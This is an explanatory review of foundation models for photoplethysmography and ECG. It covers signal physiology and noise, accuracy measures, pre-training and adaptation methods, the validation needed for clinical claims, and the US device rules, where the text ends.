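# Foundation models for photoplethysmography and ECG: the evidence needed before clinical monitoring relies on them

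## The signals, the monitoring settings and the measures of accuracy

Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back or, in a finger clip, passes through. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Hospitals began using PPG in the 1980s in the pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen, and it was added to watches and fitness bands in the 2010s (Charlton, Allen and colleagues, *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap*, 2023). Both signals are now recorded in quantities too large for any cardiologist to label by hand.

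A foundation model for heart signals is a neural network that developers train on a very large set of recordings and then reuse for many purposes. During pre-training, the network learns from unlabelled signals, for instance by filling in stretches that the developers have hidden. The developers then use a much smaller set of labelled examples to adapt it to a downstream task, which is a specific use such as estimating blood pressure or detecting atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. ECG-FM, a foundation model for ECG, has 90.9 million adjustable weights, according to Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*.

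A benchmark is a fixed dataset with known answers, and a model's score on it shows only how often the model was right on those recordings, from those people and that sensor. The model's makers must show more than this before a nurse, a doctor or the wearer of a watch acts on its output. Research has concentrated on building models. *A Scoping Review of Deep Learning Methods for Photoplethysmography Data* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found 460 papers from 2017 to 2025, 154 of them on blood pressure, and still counted insufficient validation in real-world environments among the field's main problems. How far a benchmark result generalizes depends on how the signals arise, where they come from and what the score measures.

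### One heartbeat, two signals

A normal heartbeat begins with an electrical impulse in the atria, the heart's two upper chambers. This impulse produces a small bump on the ECG, the P wave. It then crosses to the ventricles, the lower chambers that do the main pumping. Their activation produces the tall spike of the QRS complex, and their electrical recovery produces the T wave. The ECG therefore shows where an impulse started, whether it crossed and how long it took.

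After the electrical activation that the ECG records, the ventricles contract, the aortic valve opens, and a pressure wave travels down the arteries. When the wave reaches the finger or wrist, the small vessels there fill, the extra blood absorbs more light, and the sensor records a pulse. The pulse arrival time is the delay between the peak of the QRS complex (the R wave) and that pulse. It includes the pre-ejection period, before blood leaves the heart, and the transit time along the arteries. Finnegan, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *Pulse arrival time as a surrogate of blood pressure*, analysed data from 27 healthy volunteers and found that the pre-ejection period made up about 30% of the delay at rest. This matters for the many cuffless blood pressure methods that use the whole delay, because only the transit time reflects the state of the arteries.

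An atrial impulse that fails to reach the ventricles produces a P wave and no pulse. A premature beat that starts in the ventricles produces a wide QRS complex and then a weak, late pulse. A doctor can easily tell the two apart on an ECG, but on PPG both look like a missing or weak beat. Huynh, Tran and Tran (2026), in *An ECG–PPG Physiological Signal Emulator for Calibration and Validation*, built a signal generator for testing monitors on such events. Because PPG contains no P waves, premature beats can also be mistaken for atrial fibrillation. Joshi, Saraboji and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Diagnostics Using Photoplethysmography (PPG)*, note this as one cause of false predictions. According to Beermann and Duncker (2026), in *Wearable Arrhythmia Detection*, PPG also does not reliably separate fast rhythms that arise in the ventricles, which can be an emergency,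 from those that arise above them.

The ECG can also mislead, since the heart's electrical activity can continue while the heart pumps almost no blood. Although PPG is widely used, Charlton and colleagues report no consensus yet on the physiological origins of its signal. Physiology alone therefore cannot justify trusting a pattern that a network finds in a PPG waveform, so the pattern has to be tested.

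### What disturbs the signals

Movement produces noise at the same frequencies as the pulse, so a simple filter cannot remove it. But a PPG can be poor even when the wearer keeps still. Charlton, Marozas and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist*, computed the signal-to-noise ratio of laboratory recordings from 1,142 people in decibels, where 10 decibels means a tenfold ratio of power. The median was 18.6 decibels lying down, 13.7 sitting with the hand in the lap and 9.0 standing with the arm hanging. The ratio was roughly nine times as high lying down as standing. Raising the arm to heart height while standing increased the median to 16.6 decibels. A test on patients in bed uses the signal near its best, so good results there are weak evidence of accuracy in people who are standing.

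In the same study, one clean recording received a low ratio because its rhythm was irregular, so a crude filter based on quality scores might discard the recordings that a rhythm detector is meant to find.

Poor contact between sensor and skin also weakens the PPG, as does low perfusion (little blood flow through the tissue). *Photoplethysmogram Analysis and Applications*, a review, lists blood loss, cold, constricted vessels and weak heart output among the causes, with the effect growing towards the extremities. Several of these are common in intensive care, so the finger clip may work worst on the patients whom a missed event would harm most.

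The evidence on skin pigment is mixed. Melanin absorbs light, and *Quantitative evaluation of skin pigmentation effects on photoplethysmography* cites a large retrospective study, by Sjoding and colleagues, in which pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. That result concerns oxygen readings, and rhythm or pressure estimates may not fail to the same degree. In the wrist recordings, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by about 0.8 decibels for each step towards darker skin on a six-step scale in one group of participants, but did not fall significantly in the other. Without adjustment for the baseline level of returned light, the fall disappeared in the first group and the ratio rose with darker skin in the second. The researchers conclude that devices should adjust their light to the wearer. However, only six of the 1,142 participants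 had a recorded skin type in the darkest category, so the study provides very little evidence about the people for whom the worry is greatest.

ECG has different sources of noise. Breathing and movement make the baseline drift, which can look like a shift in the ST segment, the stretch after the QRS complex that doctors inspect for signs of a heart attack. Mains electricity adds interference at 50 or 60 hertz, and muscles add their own electrical activity. Filters remove much of this noise, but Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz warn that without standardised preprocessing a model's performance can collapse at a hospital with different ECG machines. Because performance depends on the filter, anyone testing the model has to test the two together.

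### Where the recordings come from

The 12-lead ECG is the diagnostic standard. Ten electrodes on the limbs and chest give twelve views of the heart, usually for ten seconds with the patient at rest. Hospital archives of 12-lead ECGs are the easiest source of labelled training data because each recording comes with a diagnostic report. A bedside monitor runs continuously, normally with fewer ECG leads and a PPG finger clip, and its alarms call a nurse who can check the patient within minutes.

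Outside the ward, a Holter monitor (a portable recorder with wired electrodes) typically records for one to three days. Adhesive patches, most of which use a single lead, record for up to 30 days. Long recordings catch rare events, but they also contain far more artefact and far more normal heartbeats for every abnormal one.

A watch's PPG sensor checks the pulse in the background, while its ECG works only when the wearer touches a second electrode, and records a single lead for 30 to 40 seconds. Stump, Brügger and Badertscher (2026), in *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, stress that an irregular-pulse notification from PPG is a prompt to record an ECG and must not count as a diagnosis. They also cite a comparison of five ECG devices in which the software classified 17 to 26% of tracings as inconclusive, although a cardiologist could read 95% of those.

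Most smart rings measure PPG at the base of the finger, and the fit affects the reading. *Vascular age estimation using a consumer wearable sleep tracker* found that ring pulses were similar in quality to those from a clinical fingertip sensor but had a different shape and a later peak. A model trained on fingertip pulses may therefore make errors on ring pulses even when the signal is clean.

### The measures of accuracy

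How common the condition is among the people tested also depends on the setting, and several familiar measures change with it. In an invented test set of 1,000 recordings, 100 come from people in atrial fibrillation. A model flags 140 recordings, 90 of them correctly, so it misses 10 cases, raises 50 false alarms and correctly leaves 850 recordings unflagged. The first four rows below use these numbers.

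| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of recordings with the condition that the model flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Specificity | Share of recordings without the condition that the model leaves unflagged | 850 of 900, or 94% |
| Positive predictive value (or precision) | Share of flags that are correct | 90 of 140, or 64% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value | 0.75 |
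| AUROC (or C-statistic) | Chance that a random recording with the condition scores higher than a random one without it | 0.95 means the right order in 95 of 100 such pairs; 0.5 is guesswork |
| Probability calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 recordings with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 have the condition |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the errors, ignoring their direction | Half the readings 5 mmHg too high, half 5 too low: 5 mmHg |
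| Mean error | Average of the errors with their signs | The same readings: 0 mmHg |
| Standard deviation of error | Spread of the errors around their mean | The same readings: 5 mmHg |

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off.

Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the condition:

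PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the invented model is used in a general population where 1% have atrial fibrillation, instead of a clinic where 10% do, its positive predictive value drops from 64% to 14%. In 1,000 people it now finds 9 of the 10 cases and raises about 55 false alarms. This calculation keeps sensitivity and specificity the same, but in practice they often change too, since the new population has milder cases and noisier signals. The unit of counting also matters, because a monitor that judges every ten-second window makes 8,640 judgements per patient per day, and a specificity of 99% would still mean about 86 false alarms.

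F1 is common in machine learning papers but is a poor guide to clinical use. In the invented test set, the same predictions give an F1 of 0.75 for finding atrial fibrillation and 0.97 for finding normal recordings. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined 32 measures for two properties. The first is that the correct probabilities get the best expected score. The second is that the measure either keeps statistical accuracy separate from the consequences of mistakes or weighs those consequences properly. F1 was the only measure with neither property.

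AUROC is more disputed. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, compared two sample scores for spotting ward patients who are about to deteriorate, which happens to about 2 in 100 patients on a given day. The score with the higher AUROC, 0.93, caught 85% of these events, but only 11% of its alerts were right. On a ward of 100 patients, staff would answer 16 calls a day to catch fewer than two real events. The other score had an AUROC of 0.88 and caught 70% of events, with 30% of its alerts right. The paper gives this as six calls a day, though its rates imply nearer five. Most wards would choose the second score despite its lower AUROC.

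AUROC does not capture the difference because it ignores prevalence and pools every cut-off, including those with too many false alarms to be usable. Romero-Brufau and colleagues therefore call it misleading for this purpose. Van Calster and colleagues disagree because they consider AUROC a sound measure of ranking. They recommend reporting it, but they also hold that no AUROC value makes a model useful. On either view, developers need to publish more than the AUROC, and for an alarm they need to report at least the sensitivity, positive predictive value and number of alerts per day at the cut-off staff will use.

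Ranking also leaves probability calibration untouched. Divide every predicted risk by 100 and the AUROC stays the same, while every patient now looks safe. The worked example in Van Calster and colleagues' paper, a model for ovarian cancer, had an AUROC of 0.91 on new patients, yet 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied. An error of that sort matters whenever a doctor treats above some level of risk. Their preferred check on the decision itself is net benefit, the share of true positives minus a weighted share of false ones:

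Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of people tested, and t is the risk at which one would act. Acting at 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one. At this threshold, the invented model's net benefit is equivalent to 84 true positives per 1,000 people in the clinic and about 3 per 1,000 in the general population, compared with zero if nobody is flagged.

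For a number such as blood pressure, the mean absolute error alone doesn't distinguish a constant offset from scatter. A device that always reads 5 mmHg too high has the same mean absolute error as the device in the table, but its mean error is 5 mmHg and its standard deviation is 0, so its maker can fix it by subtracting 5. Subtracting a constant can't correct scattered errors. The mean error alone is also insufficient, because it doesn't measure scatter. Finnegan and colleagues cite a comparison of arm cuffs with a pressure line inside the artery, in which the mean error was 1 mmHg and the standard deviation was as high as 16 mmHg. If those errors follow a bell curve, about one reading in three was wrong by more than 16 mmHg. Testers usually use the cuff as the reference standard, the measurement they treat as the truth, so part of the error they attribute to a new device may come from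 the cuff.

Developers first choose a pre-training method and adapt the network to a task. They then state the clinical claim, check that the pre-trained features beat simpler methods, and test the unchanged model on new patients, hospitals and devices. Blood pressure readings, atrial fibrillation detection and bedside alarms each need their own validation. The next steps are to set rules for poor signals, including when the model should withhold a result, then to study whether patients fare better, and finally to control the model after release.

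## How the models are pre-trained and adapted to a task

During pre-training, the network learns to solve a task whose answers usually come from the recordings themselves or from data stored with them. This pre-training task determines which properties of a heartbeat the network must represent and which it can ignore. Anyone judging a model therefore needs to know the pre-training task as well as the amount of data.

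### Cutting and scaling the waveform

Most of these models are transformers, networks first built for text, in which every unit of a sequence can use information from other units. A waveform isn't already divided into units like words, so developers have to divide it themselves. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-PPG*, took PPG from a San Francisco hospital's intensive care monitors, which had recorded more than 24,100 patients. They cut it into 30-second segments with 40 values per second, then divided each segment into 30 one-second patches. A layer of learned multipliers turns the 40 values of a patch into a list of numbers for the transformer to process.

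A one-second patch holds about one heartbeat at rest. The Cardiac Sensing Foundation Model (CSFM), which accepts ECG, PPG or both, uses patches of 0.1 seconds, about the length of a P wave (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Cardiac health assessment across scenarios and devices using a multimodal foundation model*). PPG-PT and ECG-PT, together called HeartGPT, treat each value as a unit instead of using patches (Davies, Monsen and Mandic, 2024, *Interpretable Pre-Trained Transformers for Heart Time-Series Data*). Each model takes in 500 values at a time, which covers ten seconds of PPG but only five seconds of ECG, because the sharp QRS complex needs a higher sampling rate. Five seconds contains about five beats, which is not much for judging whether a rhythm is irregular.

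Before training, developers also scale the signal. Chen and colleagues used min-max normalisation on each 30-second segment:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Min-max scaling subtracts each segment's minimum and divides by its range, so the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This removes absolute amplitude and any constant offset. If a patient's pulse shrinks to half its height, the network receives the same input as before. Relative differences in pulse height within a segment remain, including the rise and fall caused by breathing. A single movement spike ten times the height of the pulse squeezes every real beat into the bottom tenth of the scale.

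A good reason to discard amplitude is that, in PPG, it depends on the sensor's light and its contact with the skin as well as on the patient. But low perfusion also shrinks the pulse, and a network that receives only the scaled segment cannot detect the change. Z-score normalisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, also removes amplitude, and CSFM and ECG-FM both use it.

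In ECG the loss can be more serious because voltage has diagnostic meaning. Thickened heart muscle often produces taller QRS complexes, for example. Gu and colleagues illustrate CSFM's training with reports, one of which mentions low voltage in the limb leads, but a z-scored signal no longer contains millivolts. At most, the network can compare leads with one another, if they all share one scale. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) describes an ECG model that avoids this problem. Its developers kept the original 500 values per second and changed the signal only by replacing missing samples with zero. Developers whose task depends on amplitude should also preserve it in the signal, or give it to the final predictor as a separate number.

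### Predicting the hidden or upcoming signal

Generative pre-training trains the network to produce parts of the signal that it has not received. GPT-PPG predicts the next patch at each of 30 positions in a segment, using only the earlier patches, so each segment provides 30 predictions for training.

Chen and colleagues first scored the predictions by squared error, and the network collapsed: it output about 0.5 everywhere, whatever the input. They suspect two causes. Squared error suits values that can be any real number, whereas theirs lay between 0 and 1, and a clean scaled pulse is fairly symmetrical, which makes the midpoint an easy answer. They switched to a loss built on the logit-Laplace distribution, which exists only between 0 and 1. For every value x the network outputs a centre μ and a spread b, and the loss is

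loss = |logit(x) − μ| / b + log(2b) + log(x(1 − x)), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

The first term penalises prediction error, and a larger b reduces that penalty. The second term increases with b, so predicting a wide spread lowers the loss only where the signal is hard to predict. The third depends only on the signal. The logit is infinite at 0 and 1, and min-max scaling puts both values in every segment, so the developers first rescaled the signal to the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

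Davies and colleagues trained their models to predict the next value in a signal the way a language model predicts the next word. They scaled each window to run from 0 to 100 and rounded the values, giving a vocabulary of 101 whole numbers. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct next number. Guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of log 101, or about 4.6. PPG-PT reached 1.2 and ECG-PT 1.8, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.17 for the correct number. Each network is small, with 443,493 weights, and took five to six days to train on one graphics card.

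A model predicts the next PPG value better if it has learned the pulse's shape and rhythm, and Davies and colleagues argue that it must also learn something about how breathing and blood pressure alter the pulse. Much of the task is easier than that, because the next value lies 0.02 seconds ahead on a smooth curve and the last few values nearly determine it. Predicting a whole second is harder because the model must predict when the next beat will come. Neither task requires the model to distinguish a harmless irregularity from a dangerous one.

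CSFM uses masked reconstruction. Its developers hid 75% of the signal patches at random and, where a report accompanied the recording, half of the text. An encoder, the part of the network that they later keep, processes only what is visible. A smaller decoder then rebuilds the rest, and the loss covers the hidden patches alone:

loss = ‖S − Ŝ‖₂

where S is the true hidden signal and Ŝ the reconstruction. For hidden text the loss is −log p of the correct word. A ten-second, 12-lead ECG has 1,200 patches, of which the encoder receives 300.

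The network can fill many of those gaps without learning anything about disease. Heartbeats repeat, so it can copy a neighbouring beat, as Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIGMA-PPG*. In a 12-lead ECG, any two of the six limb leads are also enough to calculate the other four. With 75% of patches hidden at random, more than a third of the hidden limb-lead patches have at least two other limb leads visible at the same instant. Training on squared differences also gives tall waves more weight. If a P wave is a tenth as high as the R wave, omitting it adds only a hundredth as much to the loss per value as omitting the R wave, although a missing P wave is one of the main signs of atrial fibrillation.

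Guo and colleagues address this with a second network that chooses which patches to hide and is rewarded when the reconstruction fails. That network would otherwise hide pure noise, which cannot be reconstructed, so they steered it towards patches with a plausible height and the lopsided shape of a real pulse.

The total size of a training set can also overstate how much PPG it contains. CSFM's 1.7 million people are mostly Brazilian telehealth patients with a diagnostic ECG. The PPG comes from 7,425 intensive care patients, and its 270,562 ten-second segments add up to about 750 hours, close to the roughly 710 hours used to train the far smaller PPG-PT. Gu and colleagues drew evenly on their three datasets in each training step, so PPG appeared often in training, but it came repeatedly from the same few thousand people.

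### Pulling matching recordings together

Contrastive training asks for no reconstruction. The developers define which recordings belong together, and the network learns to give those pairs similar features, meaning the numbers it outputs for a recording, and to give other pairs different ones. For a recording i with partner i⁺, a common form of the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s(i, i⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

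Here s is the similarity between two sets of features, the sum runs over all candidate partners in the batch, and τ controls how heavily the loss penalizes wrong candidates that are almost as similar as the true partner. The loss is small when the true partner has a much higher similarity than the other candidates.

The choice of pairs determines what the features contain. Apple's method for watch signals pairs two segments from the same person. The earlier *Patient contrastive learning* did the same with 3.2 million 12-lead ECGs, and PaPaGei-P, one version of the PPG model PaPaGei, also pairs segments this way. This objective rewards features that are stable within a person and differ between people, but not features that record change. A network can therefore achieve a low loss while giving nearly the same features to a person's pulse before and during a rise in blood pressure, which is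 unhelpful if the downstream task is to track that rise.

PaPaGei's other version, PaPaGei-S, pairs segments whose pulses have a similar shape, measured by indices computed from the waveform. Pulse-PPG, trained on recordings from wearables in daily life, pairs segments that contain similar short patterns. With either objective, the model keeps more information about the waveform than it would need to pair segments from the same person.

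Geenjaar, Calhoun and colleagues (2026), in *A robust PPG foundation model using multimodal physiological supervision*, object that PaPaGei's shape indices are hard to compute on noisy segments, so developers must either discard those segments or train on wrong pairs. They also warn that when both members of a pair are noisy, the network may learn slow drifts instead of the pulse. Guo and colleagues worry that a network trained to treat altered copies of a pulse as equal may also erase the dicrotic notch, the small dip after the main peak. Both teams were promoting rival models, and several of Geenjaar's co-authors work for Dolby Laboratories, which led the development of that team's model, but the objections follow from how the losses work.

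Geenjaar and colleagues' own solution uses other sensors to determine which PPG segments are similar. Intensive care monitors record ECG and breathing along with PPG, so the team computed five numbers for every ten-second window: heart rate, its beat-to-beat variability and three measures of breathing. The loss then ranks PPG segments by how close those numbers are. Noisy PPG can stay in the training set because the ECG and breathing signals can still be used to identify similar segments. But the loss only requires the learned features to reflect those five quantities, none of which describes the arteries directly.

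*ECG-FM* (McKeen, Masood and colleagues, 2025) combines masking with contrastive learning. It hides about half of the network's intermediate representation of each five-second ECG segment and trains the network to pick the right content for each gap from among decoys. A second loss trains the network to represent neighbouring segments of the same recording similarly, on the assumption that the heart changes little within seconds. Pairing neighbouring segments avoids the distortions that other methods use to make pairs, which can damage patterns a doctor looks for. The assumption fails when an arrhythmia starts or stops between the two segments, and the loss then pushes the network to ignore the change.

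### Using ECGs, notes and diagnoses as the answer

*AnyPPG* (Nie, Fang and colleagues, 2025) paired each PPG segment with the ECG recorded at the same moment and trained with the contrastive loss in both directions, from PPG to ECG and from ECG to PPG. The existing ECG model ECGFounder guided the ECG side. The training data covered 109,909 hours from 58,796 people, and one dataset, MC-MED, supplied nearly three quarters of those hours. After training, the PPG encoder can be used without an ECG.

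Training a network to match each PPG recording to its ECG rewards any feature of the pulse that helps identify the match, above all the timing of beats. Movement noise in the PPG has no counterpart in the ECG, so this training does little to make the network represent it. The same is true of real information found only in PPG, such as the effect of arterial stiffness on the shape of the pulse as it travels to the wrist. Training also cannot make a P wave appear in PPG, so any P wave a model infers from beat timing is a guess based on correlations.

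Zhou and Desai describe a related design from Samsung, xMAE, in *Respecting Underlying Biosignal Structure*. It leaves the PPG fully visible and hides long continuous blocks of the ECG, which the network must rebuild partly from the PPG. The developers hid blocks because a network can fill scattered gaps in a smooth signal by interpolation, without using the PPG.

Text is the data most often available alongside ECGs. Scripps Research used the contrastive method to pre-train ECG-CLIP on clinicians' notes and more than 1.7 million ECGs from over 540,000 people. *ECG foundation model predicts heart disease with less data* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that the researchers tested it on heart attack, cardiac amyloidosis (protein deposits in the heart muscle) and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (abnormally thick heart muscle), using a separate dataset of more than 800,000 ECGs. With as few as ten labelled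 cases of a disease, it beat the other ECG foundation models. On average, it needed about 91% fewer labels to match the next-best model trained on the full dataset. The differences generally disappeared as the number of labels grew. ECG-CLIP's advantage is therefore greatest for rare diseases, and a hospital with thousands of labelled cases of a common arrhythmia should expect little advantage from it.

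A network trained on notes improves its training score by detecting what clinicians write down, not patterns they haven't noticed or don't think worth recording. What it learns also depends on the source of the text. *MS-ECG-FM* uses 800,034 machine-generated ECG reports, 490,780 ECG interpretations by clinicians, discharge summaries, and reports of heart ultrasounds and chest X-rays. The ultrasound and X-ray reports were matched to ECGs within seven days. Training on machine-generated reports mostly makes the network imitate the machine's software. Ultrasound reports contain findings that the ECG reader did not have, but the patient's condition may have changed between the two tests.

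Routine wording in reports also causes a problem. Thousands of patients have reports that amount to "normal", but the ordinary loss treats every report except the patient's own as a mismatch, so it pushes apart ECGs that belong together. *CardioLoom* (2026) describes a method that lets one ECG match several reports with the same template.

*CAMEL* notes that ECGFounder's developers trained it directly on expert diagnoses, and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* reports that its data comprised more than 10 million ECGs in 150 label categories. Although it was trained with labels, it counts as a foundation model because it is reused for other tasks. Its training only requires features that distinguish those 150 categories. These features suit a task close to one of the categories, but they may lack the information needed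 for a disease outside them.

| Model | Pre-training data | Amount | Objective | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-PPG | PPG, intensive care, one US hospital | Over 200 million 30-second segments | Next patch | None in July 2025 |
| HeartGPT (origin, 2024) | PPG and one-lead ECG, mostly hospital | About 710 hours of PPG, 120 of ECG | Next value | Yes |
| CSFM | ECG and reports, Brazil and US; PPG, US intensive care | 1.7 million people, 7,425 with PPG | Masked reconstruction | None in July 2025 |
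| PaPaGei (origin, 2024) | PPG, intensive care, surgery and sleep | Three datasets | Contrastive: same person, or similar pulse shape | Yes |
| Pulse-PPG | PPG, wearables in daily life | One private dataset | Contrastive: similar short patterns | Yes |
| Apple's method | PPG and ECG, wearables | 20 million PPG and 3.7 million ECG segments of 10 seconds | Contrastive: same person | None in July 2025 |
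| AnyPPG | PPG with ECG, hospital monitoring and sleep studies | 109,909 hours, 58,796 people | Contrastive: PPG with its ECG | Yes |
| ECG-FM | 12-lead ECG, public datasets | 1.4 million segments | Masking plus contrastive | Yes |
| ECG-CLIP | ECG with clinicians' notes | 1.7 million ECGs, over 540,000 people | Contrastive: ECG with its note | Unclear |
| ECGFounder | ECG with expert diagnoses | Over 10 million ECGs | Supervised, 150 label categories | Yes |

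Public weights matter to a reviewer because they allow someone other than the maker to run the pre-trained network on local recordings.

### Adapting the network to a task

The adaptation method that takes the least compute keeps the pre-trained weights fixed. Developers run labelled recordings through the network and fit a linear probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features the network outputs. Geenjaar and colleagues' model outputs 512 features, so a probe that estimates heart rate has 513 numbers to fit. Developers can also train a more flexible predictor on the same features. In several of CSFM's tasks, a predictor built from decision trees on frozen features performed nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned network.

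Nearest-neighbour classification needs no fitting. The system stores the features of labelled recordings, finds the few closest to a new recording and gives it their majority label. This can work with a handful of examples, but only if recordings with similar features tend to share the same disease status. With features from person-level contrastive pre-training, the nearest neighbours may come from similar people rather than show similar heart rhythms.

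Full fine-tuning continues training every weight on the labelled data, usually in small steps so that the network doesn't lose what it learned in pre-training. Gu and colleagues used smaller steps for layers nearer the input. Developers can also train only part of the network. To detect atrial fibrillation, Davies and colleagues trained only HeartGPT's last block and a new output layer, and the training took 11 minutes.

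McKeen and colleagues compared ways of adapting ECG-FM to a task using different numbers of labels. With the fewest labels, the linear probe did about as well as full fine-tuning on two of three tasks, and it beat networks trained from scratch for the task. With more labels, the linear probe levelled off while fine-tuning kept improving. With around 100,000 training samples, the fine-tuned model led on every task, but on the two ECG interpretation tasks the networks trained from scratch caught up as labels increased.

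Fine-tuning on labels alone can still go wrong. Chen and colleagues got much better results from GPT-PPG when they kept the pre-training exercise running alongside the task:

total loss = task loss + λ × next-patch loss

The GPT-PPG paper reduces λ gradually to zero and interprets this as a sign that the network is sensitive to the distribution of its PPG data, so a move from a finger clip in intensive care to a watch may need more than a new final layer. Where full fine-tuning takes too much computation, the paper proposes keeping the network frozen and using the likelihood that GPT-PPG assigns to a signal. When the signal looks unfamiliar, this method relies less on the features and more on a learned default answer. An unfamiliar signal may be noise, but it may also be a rare arrhythmia, for which a default answer is the wrong response.

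A smaller model can be the better product. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* compares two versions of the DeepECG model. The self-supervised version did better when labels were few, but the version trained on diagnoses was 60 times smaller and ran 29 times faster, which matters on a battery-powered device.

The choice of pre-training or adaptation method doesn't reduce the number of labels needed for testing. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a study needs around 140 people who have the condition. If the condition affects one person in 200, the study would have to test about 28,000 unselected people, even if ten cases were enough for training.

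Claims about training with few labels also depend on how the developers chose the labelled examples. In *CardioLoom*, the "1%" of training data was 1,637 patients with 5,218 ECGs, and the selection began with patients who together covered the available diagnoses. A hospital can choose patients this way only if it already knows their diagnoses.

The adaptation method also determines what must be revalidated after a change. If several tasks share one frozen network, each task still needs its own validation, and any update to the network means validating all of them again. Fine-tuning produces a separate network for each task, so updating one doesn't affect the others, but the maker has more networks to validate and maintain. With nearest neighbours, the stored examples are part of the device, and adding a patient's data to them can change the output for the next patient. Geenjaar and colleagues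 also tested probes fitted to a single wearer, reasoning that a watch can gather labels from its owner over time. The maker of such a device must validate the fitting procedure as well as the network, using recordings each wearer made after the fitting.

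## Stating the clinical claim

"The model works on PPG" can't fail a test, because it leaves open what the model outputs and what anyone does with the result. A testable claim fixes the output, the user, the people covered, the setting, their body position, how often the model runs, the action that follows, and the harm of a miss and of a false alarm. An invented claim for a watch might read:

> The watch records PPG during sleep at home in adults who have no diagnosis of hypertension (lasting high blood pressure). Every 30 days the software either notifies the wearer of possible hypertension or shows nothing. A notified wearer takes arm-cuff readings for a week and shows them to a doctor. The software notifies at least 40% of wearers who have hypertension and at most 5% of those who do not.

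Each part of the claim affects how the study should be designed. The claim covers only undiagnosed people, whose disease is often milder and harder to detect, so a developer who recruits from a hypertension clinic tests the wrong people. "During sleep" limits the claim to people lying down, so a good result would be little evidence of performance in people standing up. Samsung, by contrast, tells users taking blood pressure readings with its watch to sit with back supported, feet flat and forearms on a table, rest for five minutes, and then keep still and silent. Results obtained that way don't show how well the watch would work on a train.

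A healthy wearer with a 5% chance of a false notification each month would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year if errors were independent from month to month (1 − 0.95¹²). Errors probably recur in the same people, which would lower the yearly risk, so the developer has to measure it over a year of wear.

The action determines which errors people can tolerate. A false notification leads to a week of cuff readings and perhaps a visit to the doctor. A miss does little harm to someone who would never have checked anyway, so 40% sensitivity may be acceptable for them, but it harms a wearer who skips a check because the watch sent no notification. Samsung (2026) warns users of its irregular-rhythm feature that the absence of a notification does not mean the absence of disease.

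### One encoder, four claims

A pre-trained encoder outputs features that no nurse or wearer can act on, so it has no intended use until a developer attaches a task. The intended use is the maker's statement of what a device is for, which people it is used on, and where. It determines what evidence is required, so the evidence must be about the task rather than the encoder.

Regulators already clear software for specific uses, so products that all take an ECG as input can each need their own clearance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device under the 510(k) route when it finds the device substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. FDA (2025) cleared software from the company Tempus that looks for low ejection fraction (weak pumping) in an ECG. FDA (2026) cleared Tempus ECG-PH, which looks for signs of pulmonary hypertension, on a separate submission and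 under a different product code. Tempus (2026) counts ECG-PH as its third cleared ECG product, after those for atrial fibrillation and low ejection fraction, and Tempus has since announced clearance of another, for a leaking mitral valve.

Suppose a developer has one PPG encoder and wants to sell four products related to blood pressure.

| Claim | Output and action | Reference standard | Main risk |
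|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness trend | Wearer sees whether a night-time pattern has drifted over 30 days and adjusts habits | Cuff readings from the same people across the period, including people whose pressure changed | A flat trend reassures someone whose pressure is steadily high |
| Hypertension notification | Wearer gets a message and confirms it with a cuff | Repeated home or 24-hour cuff readings, enough to diagnose hypertension | Wearer takes silence for a clean result |
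| Blood pressure reading | Wearer or doctor sees two numbers in mmHg and may change medication | Cuff readings by trained observers close in time, or a pressure line in an artery | A falsely low number delays treatment, or a falsely high one leads to needless drugs |
| Intensive-care alarm for low pressure | Nurse goes to the bedside within minutes | Continuous pressure from a line in an artery | A missed fall in pressure, or so many false alarms that staff respond slowly |

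Success on one row is weak evidence of success on the next. Person-level contrastive training teaches a model to produce similar features for recordings from the same person, so those features may support the notification but not the trend, which consists entirely of change within one person. The reading needs accuracy in mmHg across the whole range, while the notification needs only a good cut-off. The alarm has to work in patients with low perfusion, and scaling the signal can hide low perfusion from the encoder.

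The clinical claim also depends on how the device is initialised. Samsung requires users to initialise its watch with an upper-arm cuff every 28 days, so its claim applies only to people who own a cuff and keep using it. A developer who wants to drop that step would need to test the new claim separately.

### Where US law divides wellness products from medical devices

In US law a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no relation to disease. A product that estimates blood pressure from PPG may or may not be a device, depending on what the maker intends. FDA infers that intent from the product's design and the way it reaches buyers, as well as from the maker's statements.

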